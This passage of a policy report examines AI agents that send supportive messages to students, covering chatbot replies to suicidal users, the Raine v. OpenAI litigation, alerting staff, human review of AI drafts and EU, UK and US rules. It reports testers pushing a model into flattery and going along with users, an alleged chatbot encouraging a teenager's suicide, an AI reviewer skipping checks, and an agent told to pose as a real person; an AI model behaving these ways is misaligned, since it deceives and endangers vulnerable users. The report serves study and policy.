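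Training may add to the problem. Peart and colleagues suggest that developers have focused on explicit statements of suicidal intent, which are easy to write into a policy and test, and neglected signs that build up slowly. They also point to OpenAI's published rules for its models, under which concern for a user's wellbeing must never override the user's request. A model that follows this rule might finish the shopping list and not mention the missed meals. Anthropic asks its models to share information that users would want even if they haven't asked for it, and its models did better in the test. But the two companies' models differ in many other ways, so the researchers propose giving one model each kind of instruction and comparing the results.

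Experiments suggest that assistants respond less well when signs of distress are spread over several turns, but the evidence is incomplete. In one study that Peart and colleagues cite, assistants intervened appropriately in 87.5% of cases when a user's messages about suicide arrived as a single prompt, and in 50% when they arrived over five turns. The single prompt also told the assistant to consider everything the user had said, which could explain part of the gap. Rein and colleagues found a smaller difference, 74.2% for single messages and 68.5% for conversations of mostly three turns, but the longer conversations may have been harder for reasons other than length. They tried to find where replies got worse, but gave up because their clinicians agreed little about individual turns.

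They also published 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make one small model misbehave. The testers succeeded in 18, most often by getting the model to flatter them or go along with whatever they said. Ordinary students wouldn't try so hard, but someone who is very unwell may push in the same direction for weeks.

A university can rely less on how the model behaves late in a long conversation by using a separate detector, like Sword Health's. When the detector finds a risk, the system can replace the model's reply with words that clinicians wrote in advance. The system should also keep track of the risk when the subject changes. If a student writes that she wants to die and then asks for help with her references, the system can help with the references, but it should still alert someone.

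*Raine v. OpenAI* is the best-known lawsuit over a chatbot's replies to a suicidal user. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in the spring of 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed the first suit of its kind against OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT became his suicide coach and systematically isolated him from the people he loved.

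OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused a teenager's death by suicide. In its November 2025 response to the lawsuit, the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). The company also argued that the complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that needed more context (OpenAI, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation*, 2025).

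Both accounts can be true, because a chatbot can recommend help many times and still say harmful things in between. Even if OpenAI's account is right, a hundred recommendations are reason to doubt that one more would have been enough. A system should count how often it has told someone to seek help and alert a human when the number is high.

No court has yet decided who is right. In February 2026 a California court grouped the case with other suits against OpenAI as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and the families' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). Judge Ethan Schulman approved the families' lead lawyers in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The litigation was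 still going on at the start of December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible. Eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI separately (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

### Who should get the alert?

Some American schools already use a chatbot that passes serious cases to staff. EdSurge's *With Teens Comfortable Confiding in AI, Should Schools Embrace It* describes one such case in Putnam County, Florida. At about 7 p.m., school counsellor Brittani Phillips got a "severe" alert about an eighth-grade boy who had been using Alongside, an app in which students talk about their problems with a cartoon llama. Phillips spent the evening on the phone with his mother and also called the police. The boy is now in ninth grade and makes a point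 of greeting her in the hall.

Phillips believes that the call built trust with the family. No one can know what would have happened without the alert, or whether the police were necessary. But the alert went to someone who knew the school and could speak to the boy's mother that night. Education Week (2026) describes a risk assessment that rated Alongside as low risk and Sonar, a service where students text human coaches, as minimal risk. Both did significantly better than the other apps in the assessment, even though the underlying technology was similar. These ratings support keeping people involved, but they don't measure whether students are safer.

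By February of the following school year, Phillips had received 19 severe alerts, some about the same student, from 393 active users. One counsellor can manage that many, but at the same rate a university with 20,000 users would get about 970 over the same period, or more than five a day if the period was six months. Younger pupils may trigger more alerts than university students, but an institution should estimate how many it will get before it promises that someone will respond.

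Some of Phillips's alerts were jokes. A few boys typed that a relative had abused them, to see whether anyone would react. She talks to them in person and watches how they respond, and fewer boys test the system each year. If a boy doesn't seem sorry, she tells his parents. Telling them may be reasonable after a prank, but a child who isn't sorry may have been telling the truth. If the claim is about someone at home, the school needs to rule out abuse before calling the parents.

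Phillips tells students that their chats are confidential until they can't be. A therapist would say something similar, but Privacy International's *AI counselors used in schools raise concerns* points out that these tools don't fall under the same privacy rules as human therapists. Alerting someone is most justified when a life may be at risk, because a student who survives can forgive a breach of confidence. However, students who expect an alert may say nothing. A sensible compromise is to promise privacy for ordinary sadness, name the few things that will trigger an alert, and keep to that list.

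Parents are usually the people to tell about a 13-year-old, but most university students are adults. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced alerts for parents of teenage ChatGPT users. If its systems detect a possible risk, a small team of trained people reviews the case and can contact a parent who has linked their account to the teenager's. The company accepted that there would be some false alarms. A parent can get to a child at home faster than a counsellor can, but can also be the reason for the child's distress. An alert can also out a student to their family, as happened in Durham.

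Letting users name a trusted contact avoids some of these problems, and OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was exploring this for teenagers. At a university, the contact could be a sister, a flatmate or a tutor, and the student could change the name at any time, since relationships may end during the year. A brief alert such as "Amira may need someone to check on her tonight" gives a friend enough to act on without revealing what she wrote. But a friend may be asleep or may panic, so trusted contacts should supplement on-call staff rather than replace them.

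**Police.** Sending the police to a student's door makes sense if she is in immediate danger and nobody else can reach her in time. It is much harder to justify based on a software alert alone, because many alerts are false and police in Tennessee arrested a girl over a joke. A person should first read the conversation and try to call the student. If that fails, a warden, a friend or a mental health crisis team may be able to get to her. In a few cases the delay from these steps could be fatal, so staff should be able to skip them when a student says she has already hurt herself.

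Students use Alongside outside school hours, so Phillips's alerts arrive when she is at home. A system that relies on one committed counsellor checking her phone will fail when she can't be reached, such as during a flight. Larger universities can run a rota, and smaller ones can share one or pay for a 24-hour service. A university that can afford none of these should send its messages early in the day, when staff are there to deal with most of the replies. Its agent should also say plainly that nobody at the university will read a reply before 9 a.m., and give the number of a helpline that is open now.

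## What does human review add, and what does it cost?

Human review can catch false statements and clumsy wording before a student sees them. Reviewers are worse at spotting what a message leaves out, and they may check less carefully after reading hundreds of acceptable drafts. No study discussed here compares AI-written supportive messages with and without a reviewer, so the evidence comes from studies of people who wrote supportive replies with AI help, and of tutors, advisers and doctors who checked AI drafts on other subjects.

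### Five levels of review

A tutor can write a message herself and take suggestions from an AI, or she can approve each message that an AI has written. Staff can also read only the messages that a filter flags, or read a sample after everything has gone out. At the lowest level, nobody reads anything. Each arrangement can catch different failures:

| Level | Wrong facts | Wrong recipient | Wrong tone | Missed distress |
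|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes with AI help | Yes, if she checks them | Usually, since she chose whom to write to | Usually | If she has read the student's recent messages |
| A person approves every message | Yes, if she opens the records | Only if she can see why the system chose this student | Usually | If she has read the student's recent messages |
| A person sees flagged messages | Only if the filter compares the text with the records | Rarely | Sometimes | Depends on the filter |
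| A person reads a sample after sending | Too late for these students | Too late for these students | Too late for these students | Late, though staff can still phone |
| Nobody looks | No | No | No | No |

Reading a sample of messages after they are sent may reveal a fault in time to fix next week's, but it isn't human review in the strict sense, because nobody can stop the messages already sent.

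A reviewer also needs to know something about the recipient. An agent might draft "You've missed three classes, but it's never too late to catch up!" for a student who wrote to the department last week about her father's funeral. A reviewer who knew about the funeral would stop the message, but one who saw only the text would approve it, because it is friendly and probably accurate.

Human review, however thorough, does not make an unwanted message welcome. It also does not resolve the objection to machine authorship that people raised over Koko and the Vanderbilt email.

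### How much reading it takes

If an agent sends 10,000 messages a week and one in 1,000 is harmful, it sends ten harmful messages a week. The rate can be far worse, as AI Village's error-filled emails showed. At 30 seconds each, staff would need about 83 hours a week to read all 10,000, which is more than two full-time jobs. Thirty seconds is enough to read a few sentences but not to open the student's record.

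Reading a random 5% of messages before they are sent takes about four hours, but catches on average only 0.5 of the ten harmful messages. In about 60% of weeks it would catch none. Even these figures assume that the reviewer recognises every harmful message she reads.

Samples are more useful for estimating how often the agent goes wrong, though a clean sample can be falsely reassuring. If a proportion *p* of messages is harmful, the chance that 500 random ones are all sound is about (1 − *p*)<sup>500</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the sample leaves reasonably plausible:

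$$(1-p)^{500} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{500} = 0.6\%$$

The agent could therefore still be sending 60 harmful messages a week. To lower this limit to one in 1,000, staff would need to read about 3,000 messages without finding a harmful one, which would take six weeks at 500 a week. They would have to start again after any substantial change to the model or its instructions.

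A filter can help staff catch more harmful messages in the same four hours. If it flags 80% of harmful messages and 5% of harmless ones, staff read about 508 messages and have a chance to stop eight of the ten harmful ones. Real filters may do worse, especially if the model that wrote a message also checks it and repeats the mistake. Staff should also read some unflagged messages to learn what the filter misses.

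Labels can mislead reviewers too. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026) reports that Alongside, a school chatbot, labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None". A counsellor scanning the dashboard might have skipped it. Prothero's *Mental Health Apps for Students Are Growing* (2026) reports that Alongside's Elsa Friis said the company had since implemented the assessment's recommendations.

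Having someone read a random batch of 200 messages before the other 9,800 go out takes little work and helps catch faulty instructions. If a bad instruction spoils 5% of messages, the batch will almost certainly contain several of them. The check offers little protection against rare failures, since a harm that occurs once in 1,000 messages would appear in fewer than one batch in five.

### Writing with AI help

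The best-known trial of people writing supportive messages with AI help tested HAILEY, a tool that suggests more empathic wording. Sharma, Lin and colleagues recruited 300 people from TalkLife, an online peer-support platform (*Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*, 2022; journal version 2023). Each person wrote replies to ten existing posts, and the researchers randomly chose who could use HAILEY. It might suggest replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!", and the writer could accept, edit or ignore the suggestion.

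Other TalkLife users found the AI-assisted reply more empathic in 46.9% of comparisons and the unassisted reply in 37.4%, and rated the rest as ties. Splitting the ties evenly gives the assisted replies about 55%, a small advantage. An automatic empathy score rose by 19.6%, but only from 1.48 to 1.77 on a scale from 0 to 6. People who found it hard to write supportive replies gained more, scoring 1.74 with HAILEY and 1.25 without it.

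The researchers removed posts about suicide and self-harm, and they didn't measure how the replies affected the people who had written the posts. They also didn't include a group of replies written by AI alone. The HAILEY study is therefore evidence that AI can help a person write replies, but not that human review improves AI-written ones. To test this, a university could show students an AI draft and a staff member's edited version, without saying which is which, and ask which they would rather receive.

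AI can also coach people without writing anything for them to send. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (2026), 968 people tried to support an AI that was playing someone in trouble. They reported feeling empathy but often failed to express it. Personal feedback from an AI coach helped them express it better without making their replies sound alike. A tutor could practise this way and later write her own messages, although the experiment didn't test whether real people in distress benefited.

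Writers worry about losing control of the message. For *PeerPen*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 people who had used AI to draft or revise replies to mental health posts. The interviewees found replying less burdensome and felt more confident, but wanted to decide what to keep and send. Like the psychologist Anat Perry, they expected such tools to make readers doubt messages people had written without AI.

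The type of help an AI gives may affect how much writers feel the work is their own. In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, 2026), 401 people wrote gratitude reflections or letters with an AI that either suggested text or asked questions when they paused. People found the text suggestions easier to use, but those who accepted more of them felt less in control of their writing. The questions gave people a stronger sense that the work was their own, though some people overlooked them. If a tutor is writing to a student whose mother has died, an AI that asks "What do you remember about her mother?" might be more useful than one that supplies a finished paragraph.

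### Approving AI drafts

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports a maths tutoring trial in which 17 human tutors checked every message that an AI drafted for pupils at five British secondary schools. The tutors sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. Of their edits to the rest, 44.3% changed the pacing, often because the AI kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience, and 19.5% changed the tone or persona, which affected about one in 20 of all drafts.

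A later check of the drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten found only five factual errors and nothing harmful. This count may leave out errors in the drafts they had sent unchanged. Even so, the tutors seem to have contributed more through tone and timing than through fact-checking. One said the AI's emojis came across as "a bit fake". Another liked to greet returning pupils, which the AI couldn't do because it had no information about earlier sessions. Tone matters even more in a supportive message, so reviewers might well change a larger share of those.

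University advisers also distinguish between a correct answer and one they would let an AI send. Jiang, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *AdvisorX*, asked eight advisers at an American university to review AI drafts for four invented student questions. The advisers rated their willingness to leave the reply to the AI at an average of 4.12 out of 5 for a simple factual question, but 2.88 for a student who might fail a course. Most thought the draft to that student was accurate, but half thought its tone was inadequate, and one wanted the reply to start by asking what had gone wrong that semester. The study had only eight advisers and no real students, so it is better evidence of what advisers object to than of how common the objections are.

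Review can also take up the time AI was supposed to save. One adviser said that if he had to verify every response, the tool "didn't help me at all". Hospitals and clinics have had the same problem with AI-drafted replies to patients. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts. The software had produced a draft for every message, including the 80% that staff never answered. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt less burdened. A Dartmouth analysis of more than 146,000 patient conversations found that drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal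 Replies* (2026).

Clinicians seem to select the better drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated system to count errors in 1,570 drafts, and found 0.27 errors per draft among those that clinicians used and 0.69 among those they discarded. However, failures to direct a patient to more urgent care were 1.1 percentage points more common in the drafts they used. Clinicians used only 132 drafts, so that difference amounts to one or two messages and could easily be due to chance. The pattern is still plausible, because omissions are harder to notice than false statements.

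### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on what a machine proposes and to discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies in settings such as aviation found that people overlooked problems that an automated system had failed to flag and acted on its incorrect advice. A message reviewer could approve a cheerful note to a student whose last reply was alarming, or pass on the wrong date for a resit. The bias seems to vary with the task, the screen design and whether people are accountable for the result.

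In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer questions about skin disease, then see an AI's answer with its sources and decide whether to change their own. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, and the doctor kept the right answer in 31 of them. Doctors kept it in only 8 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 23 of the other 25.

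The researchers don't call this indiscriminate deference, since the doctors still rejected much of the bad advice. They also didn't randomise how convincing the sources were, so the cases with convincing sources may have been harder. But a line such as "Our records show that you missed three seminars" could reassure a reviewer in the same way, even if its tone is wrong. Unlike most message reviewers, the doctors also had the advantage of committing to an answer before they saw the AI's.

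Trust can reduce effort as well. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI model that reviewed business briefs. When told that the drafts had an error rate of 3%, instead of the true 30%, the model looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. When told the true rate, it always looked something up and no wrong figure got through. People may behave differently, but they also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, a related weakness that psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. If one message in 1,000 were harmful, someone who read 500 a week would see a harmful one about every two weeks.

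A university can measure how many harmful messages a reviewer catches by planting test messages in the queue and blocking them from going out. If she stops 14 of 20 planted messages, she might miss about three of ten real ones among 10,000 messages, even if she reads them all. She could miss more than that, because planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

Better displays may not make human reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that showed reviewers an AI agent's assumptions. The reviewers found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate.

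At Sonar, a service where students text human coaches, an AI suggests replies, but a coach is responsible for every message. A coach has about 15 active conversations on average and may have 30 or more in a busy hour, which leaves at most two minutes for each if all need attention. Common Sense Media warns that coaches may start approving suggestions without enough thought. It recommends training coaches on typical AI errors, rewarding them for catching mistakes, and regularly checking the logs.

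### Sorting messages by risk

If some messages are much riskier than others, staff can focus their review on the riskier ones. Jiang and colleagues propose letting the AI answer routine factual questions without review, while advisers handle the cases where they prefer to step in. Supportive messages need a similar division.

Praise for a finished task, such as "Well done, you've completed Unit 3", can probably go out without individual review if staff have approved the wording. Checking the same sentence each time adds nothing, and any factual mistake will come from the course record. But the system has no information about the rest of the student's life, so the praise may seem crass if she finished the unit in a hospital waiting room. It may also become tiresome with repetition.

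After a failed exam, a generated message of encouragement can arrive as soon as the results do, when hundreds of students may want to know what happens next, and it can include each student's resit date. But a wrong date could set a student back a year, and the model has no information on whether she failed because she was ill, working nights or barely studying. Some students will reveal serious distress in their replies. Review is also feasible, since if 300 students fail, a reviewer who spends two minutes on each message needs ten hours, once or twice a year. A university that can't spare ten hours could send a fixed text with the resit date and an adviser's name.

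Supporters of sending condolences automatically can argue that a bereaved student at a large university might otherwise hear nothing, or get only a warning about her attendance. But if the record is wrong, the system may console someone whose mother is alive. Having a busy administrator approve the message doesn't add the sympathy it lacks. Deaths are also rare enough that automation saves little time, since 20 personal notes at ten minutes each take less than three and a half hours. The software would be more useful if it asked a tutor to write and stopped the attendance warnings.

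The three kinds of message need different records and off-switches:

| Message | What to record | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed praise | The wording, who approved it, the event that triggered it and who received it | The student's opt-out, a pause after bad news, or staff withdrawing the template |
| Encouragement after a failed exam | The full text, the data and model version behind it, the reviewer's edits and any reply | A hold on one student, or on the whole batch if a mark or date is in doubt |
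| Condolence | Who reported the death, who confirmed it and who will write, but no more private detail than staff need | A bereavement flag that pauses automatic messages from every university system until a person lifts it |

An off-switch should cut the agent's access to email and cancel any queued emails, rather than just tell the agent to stop. Staff should practise using the switch before term starts and time how long it takes. If the agent can send 10,000 emails in five minutes, a switch that only one person can use, and only in office hours, will usually be used too late.

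## What rules govern automated messages in schools and universities?

None of the main EU, British or Californian rules in force in early December 2026 requires a person to read an AI agent's supportive message before it goes out. A university can generally send such messages to adults if it handles their data lawfully and, in the EU, makes sure they know an AI is writing. The rules for children are stricter. England's official standards for AI in schools discourage products from drawing pupils into talking about their feelings, and from July 2027 California will limit how companion chatbots contact and talk to children.

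Some of these rules are laws, which regulators and courts can enforce. Others are official standards or voluntary codes. Breaking these is not illegal in itself, but a school can bind a supplier to them by writing them into the contract.

### The EU's AI Act and data protection law

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, dates the ban to 2 February 2025. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice. The European Commission's guidelines place written text outside it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, so the ban does not cover an agent that judges from a student's written messages whether the student is sad.

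An agent may therefore label a student as sad because she wrote "I can't face Monday" in an email, but it may not infer that from her face on a webcam. The law firm Freshfields notes that keystroke patterns also count as biometric data. Software that inferred sadness from how slowly she typed the sentence could therefore break the ban.

The Act's reasons for the ban are that emotion recognition is unreliable and that students and employees have little power to object to it. Both reasons also apply to text, since systems that detect emotion in text make many mistakes and a student can't easily avoid writing to her university. The best defence of treating text differently is that people have more control over what they write than over their faces.

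The exception for medical and safety reasons is narrow. The guidelines limit therapeutic uses to certified medical devices, and safety uses to protecting life and health. Monitoring general wellbeing, such as detecting stress or burnout, doesn't qualify, so a university couldn't use lecture-hall cameras to look for lonely students. Lawyers disagree about whether the ban covers systems that infer intentions, such as an intention to self-harm. The Future of Privacy Forum considers this unclear, while Freshfields interprets the guidelines as banning them. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court may have to decide.

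Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission. William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* explains that an AI agent must also disclose on whose behalf it is acting. Instructions telling an agent to "make sure that you are a real person", like those used on the Chinese course, would be hard to reconcile with Article 50.

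Simple rule-based automation falls outside Article 50(1), according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. A fixed notification like Beacon's would probably not need an AI label, but a chatbot that discusses it with the student would need one. A generated email that nobody can answer is harder to classify, because the duty depends on whether the system interacts directly with people. Labelling it anyway would take the university almost no effort. The duty usually falls on the company that makes the system, but a university that commissions an agent and runs it under its own name may count as the provider.

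**High-risk systems.** The Act sets stricter requirements, including human oversight, for AI that decides admissions, evaluates what students have learned or monitors exams for cheating. Sending encouragement isn't on that list, but an agent that also assessed students' progress and used the result to steer their learning might be covered. These requirements were due to apply to education in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

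For an agent that reads attendance records and emails, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) matters more than the AI Act. An institution needs a legal basis to use any personal data, and must meet a further condition if the data concern health. A prediction that a student is depressed is health data, even if the software derived it from a list of missed seminars, which usually isn't.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. An encouraging email probably doesn't reach that level, but automatically removing a student from her course would. Having a person make the final decision may not avoid the restriction. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, producing a score for a student's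 risk of dropping out could count if staff almost always follow it.

### Standards and codes in the UK

The UK kept most of the GDPR when it left the EU. In 2025, Parliament relaxed the limits on automated decisions but kept stricter limits for significant decisions based on health data.

Jisc's voluntary *Code of practice for wellbeing and mental health analytics* explains how universities and colleges can meet these requirements. It allows consent as the basis for a wellbeing app that students choose to use, but not for a system that checks all students, or a whole group, to find those who may need support. That kind of system has to rely on other provisions, such as those for preventive medicine or for protecting people at risk. For preventive medicine, the law requires a professional with a duty of confidentiality to be responsible, so the head of counselling might qualify but an IT manager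 wouldn't.

Northumbria included only students who had consented. Jisc reports that over 70% agreed during the pilot and about half in the later trial.

The code's stricter rules apply when the purpose changes from supporting learning to identifying possible health problems. A message such as "You missed Tuesday's lab, and here are the slides" supports learning. An instruction to find students who seem low and cheer them up triggers the stricter rules, even if it uses the same attendance records.

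The code also has practical advice on consent and mistakes:

- A student who mentions an illness to get extra time in exams should have a separate choice about whether the university uses that information to assess her wellbeing.
- If a student objects, the university should normally just stop, although the law may only require it to consider her circumstances.
- Support must be available before the system starts looking for people who need it.
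- A student whom the system flagged by mistake may need support because of the mistake.

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* standards, updated on 19 January 2026, are for companies that supply AI products to schools and colleges in England. They aren't intended for universities and aren't law, though they refer to laws that suppliers must follow. In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (2026), Davies writes that many of the January changes reflect what students said in a consultation, and suspects that many of the tools schools are using or considering don't yet comply.

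If a school follows these standards closely, its agent can send very few supportive messages:

| Message to a pupil | How it fits the standards |
|---|---|
| "You have completed Unit 3." | Fine, because it is about the task |
| "I'm so proud of you!" | Poor, because it implies that the product has feelings |
| "How are you feeling today?" | Poor, because it invites the pupil to share something personal |
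| "Your classmates have all finished this." | Poor, because it uses social pressure |
| "You can always trust me." | Poor, because it could weaken her ties to other people |

The minister gave the government's reasons in the Department for Education's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*, saying that children can trust AI too much and share too much with it when it imitates human social cues. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives this claim only limited support, but it included only adults, and children may react more strongly.

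Under the standards, products should also look for signs of distress, including mentions of self-harm, phrases such as "no one will help" and sudden increases in use at night. The product should then direct the pupil to human help or alert the school's designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection. A school must enter that person's contact details before it can switch the product on. The mental health section doesn't specify how many false alarms are acceptable.

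One requirement is that products should respond to distress in "non-validating" language, probably so that they don't endorse a delusion or a pupil's belief that she is worthless. If a supplier took this too literally, its product might reply coldly to a frightened child. A reply such as "That sounds very hard, and Mr Khan can talk to you today" acknowledges the child's distress without agreeing that her situation is hopeless.

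### American privacy and chatbot laws

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) is a federal law that protects student records at schools and universities that receive federal education funding. It gives parents rights over their child's records until the child turns 18 or starts college, when those rights pass to the student. An institution can share records with a vendor without consent if the vendor does work that staff would otherwise do, is under the institution's direct control, and uses the records only for that work. A university could therefore give attendance records to a messaging company without asking students. FERPA doesn't regulate what the messages say, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that students can't sue under it.

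The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires commercial online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. A school can sometimes consent for the parents, but only for educational uses. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces COPPA and can also act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices. For example, it could pursue a vendor that falsely promised schools that a counsellor would read every message. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they check the effects of their companion chatbots on children.

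Some states restrict AI therapy. A 2025 Illinois law bars AI from conducting therapeutic conversations with clients or making therapeutic decisions on its own. A Nevada law from the same year bars public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of counsellors, psychologists and social workers. A message congratulating a student on her coursework is unlikely to count as therapy, but six weeks of messages teaching her to challenge anxious thoughts might.

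The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. They must also have a procedure for conversations about suicide, which includes referring users to a crisis service. Someone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

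California's definition of a companion chatbot depends on what a system can do, so it could cover much more than companion apps. Crowell & Moring's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warns that it may include ordinary website assistants. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or a business's operations. A university agent that sends one-way reminders probably isn't a companion chatbot, but one that remembers a student's breakup and asks about it the following week might be.

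On 10 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a second law, named after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties start on 1 July (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Until the new law takes effect, the first law's protections for children still apply when an operator knows that a user is a minor. They include a reminder at least every three hours to take a break.

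GovBuddy's *SB 1119* reproduces the text of Adam's Law. Under the law, operators that allow child users must turn off push notifications and memory of past conversations by default, though the rule on memory is somewhat looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, claiming a special understanding of the child or suggesting that the child needs to return often. These provisions address several of the ways that messages a chatbot sends first could increase dependence.

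Adam's Law exempts universities and colleges that provide a companion chatbot only for use in educational settings, but it has no similar exemption for schools. Even a university might not be exempt if its agent writes to students late at night about loneliness, since a court could decide that this isn't an educational setting.

Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators will have to alert parents about threats of self-harm. Under the law's text, however, when a threat is credible and imminent, operators must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Once they know that a child has seriously harmed herself because of chatbot conversations, they must notify a parent if practicable.

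Other states have passed chatbot laws. Colorado's 2026 law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, according to Eichen and Leong. Many states protect children only when an operator knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | An institution's own agent | Companion apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on inferring emotions | Law, in force | Covered if it uses faces, voices or typing patterns | Covered only when used in education or at work |
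| EU duty to disclose AI | Law, in force | Covered if it interacts with people | Covered |
| EU high-risk rules for education | Law, but delayed until December 2027 | Covered if it also does tasks such as marking or admissions | Rarely covered |
| GDPR and UK GDPR | Law, in force | Covered | Covered |
| England's AI product standards | Official standards | Covered in schools and colleges | Covered if supplied for education |
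| Jisc's wellbeing code | Voluntary | Covered in universities and colleges | Not covered |
| FERPA | US law, in force | Covered if the institution has federal education funding | Not covered unless a school supplies the records |
| COPPA | US law, in force | Covers the vendor if users are under 13 | Covered if users are under 13 |
| California's SB 243 | Law, in force | Possibly covered if it can sustain a relationship | Covered |
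| Adam's Law | Signed, with most duties from July 2027 | Possibly covered in schools, mostly exempt in universities | Covered, with most duties only if children are allowed |

### One agent in a university and a school

Suppose an English university buys an agent that reads attendance records, selects adult students who have missed several classes, and sends them encouraging messages that nobody reviews. A school then buys the same agent for its 13-year-old pupils.

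A university probably has a legal basis for using attendance records to send messages about attendance, since this is part of its ordinary work as an educator. If an AI agent tries to identify students with poor mental health, the university must also meet one of the further legal conditions for using health data, and a counselling professional should be in charge. In both cases, before the agent sends anything, the university should carry out a data protection impact assessment, which is a written analysis of the risks to students and how to reduce them.

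The school can make a similar case for using its attendance records. A 13-year-old in the UK can consent to many online services, but a school shouldn't rely on that consent, because she can't easily refuse something her teachers want. In the United States, COPPA stops covering children when they turn 13, but their parents keep their FERPA rights for years afterward.

Data protection law doesn't give universities a simple choice between opt-in and opt-out. It would be sensible to send attendance notices unless a student opts out, but to send messages about mood only if the student opts in. Attendance notices would then still reach students who never state a preference. Students who opt out of supportive messages should still receive exam dates and fee notices, so universities need to keep separate lists for supportive and administrative messages.

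In schools, parents should learn about the agent before it sends anything, and pupils should be able to stop the messages without explaining why to a teacher. In California, Adam's Law would keep a covered agent's push notifications off unless a parent turned them on. The law doesn't define push notifications, so whether it covers emails is unclear. According to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026), the same package of laws lets families opt out of school laptops.

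**Disclosure.** The university's message could begin, "This is an automated message written by AI for the Student Support Office. We sent it because you missed three seminars." This tells the student that AI wrote the message, who is responsible for it and which data prompted it. The same wording would also suit a university in the EU. The school should avoid giving the agent a name, face or personality, and its messages should say "this system" instead of "I".

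The school needs a crisis protocol before the agent starts, since it can't activate a compliant product without naming a safeguarding lead. It also has to decide what happens when a pupil replies during the summer holidays. The standards refer to an "agreed timescale" for urgent alerts, so the school and supplier have to set a time limit and make sure someone is available to meet it. The agent shouldn't start conversations about feelings, so if a pupil needs to be asked whether she is thinking about suicide, a member of staff should usually ask.

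The university has more freedom, but Jisc's code expects it to have support available before it switches on the agent. For example, it shouldn't do so in the week before Christmas if the counselling service is about to close.

**The vendor contract.** Both institutions should require the supplier to do the following:

- use students' data only to provide this service, without training other models on them
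- delete data by a stated date, including any copies held by subcontractors
- give notice before changing the model or its instructions, so that staff can test the new version
- keep each message with the data behind it, and hand these over quickly after a complaint
- let the institution stop all messages itself, at any hour

The school should also ask the supplier to show how the product meets each government standard. A salesperson's assurance that it is "DfE compliant" isn't enough because, under the standards, suppliers should provide evidence.

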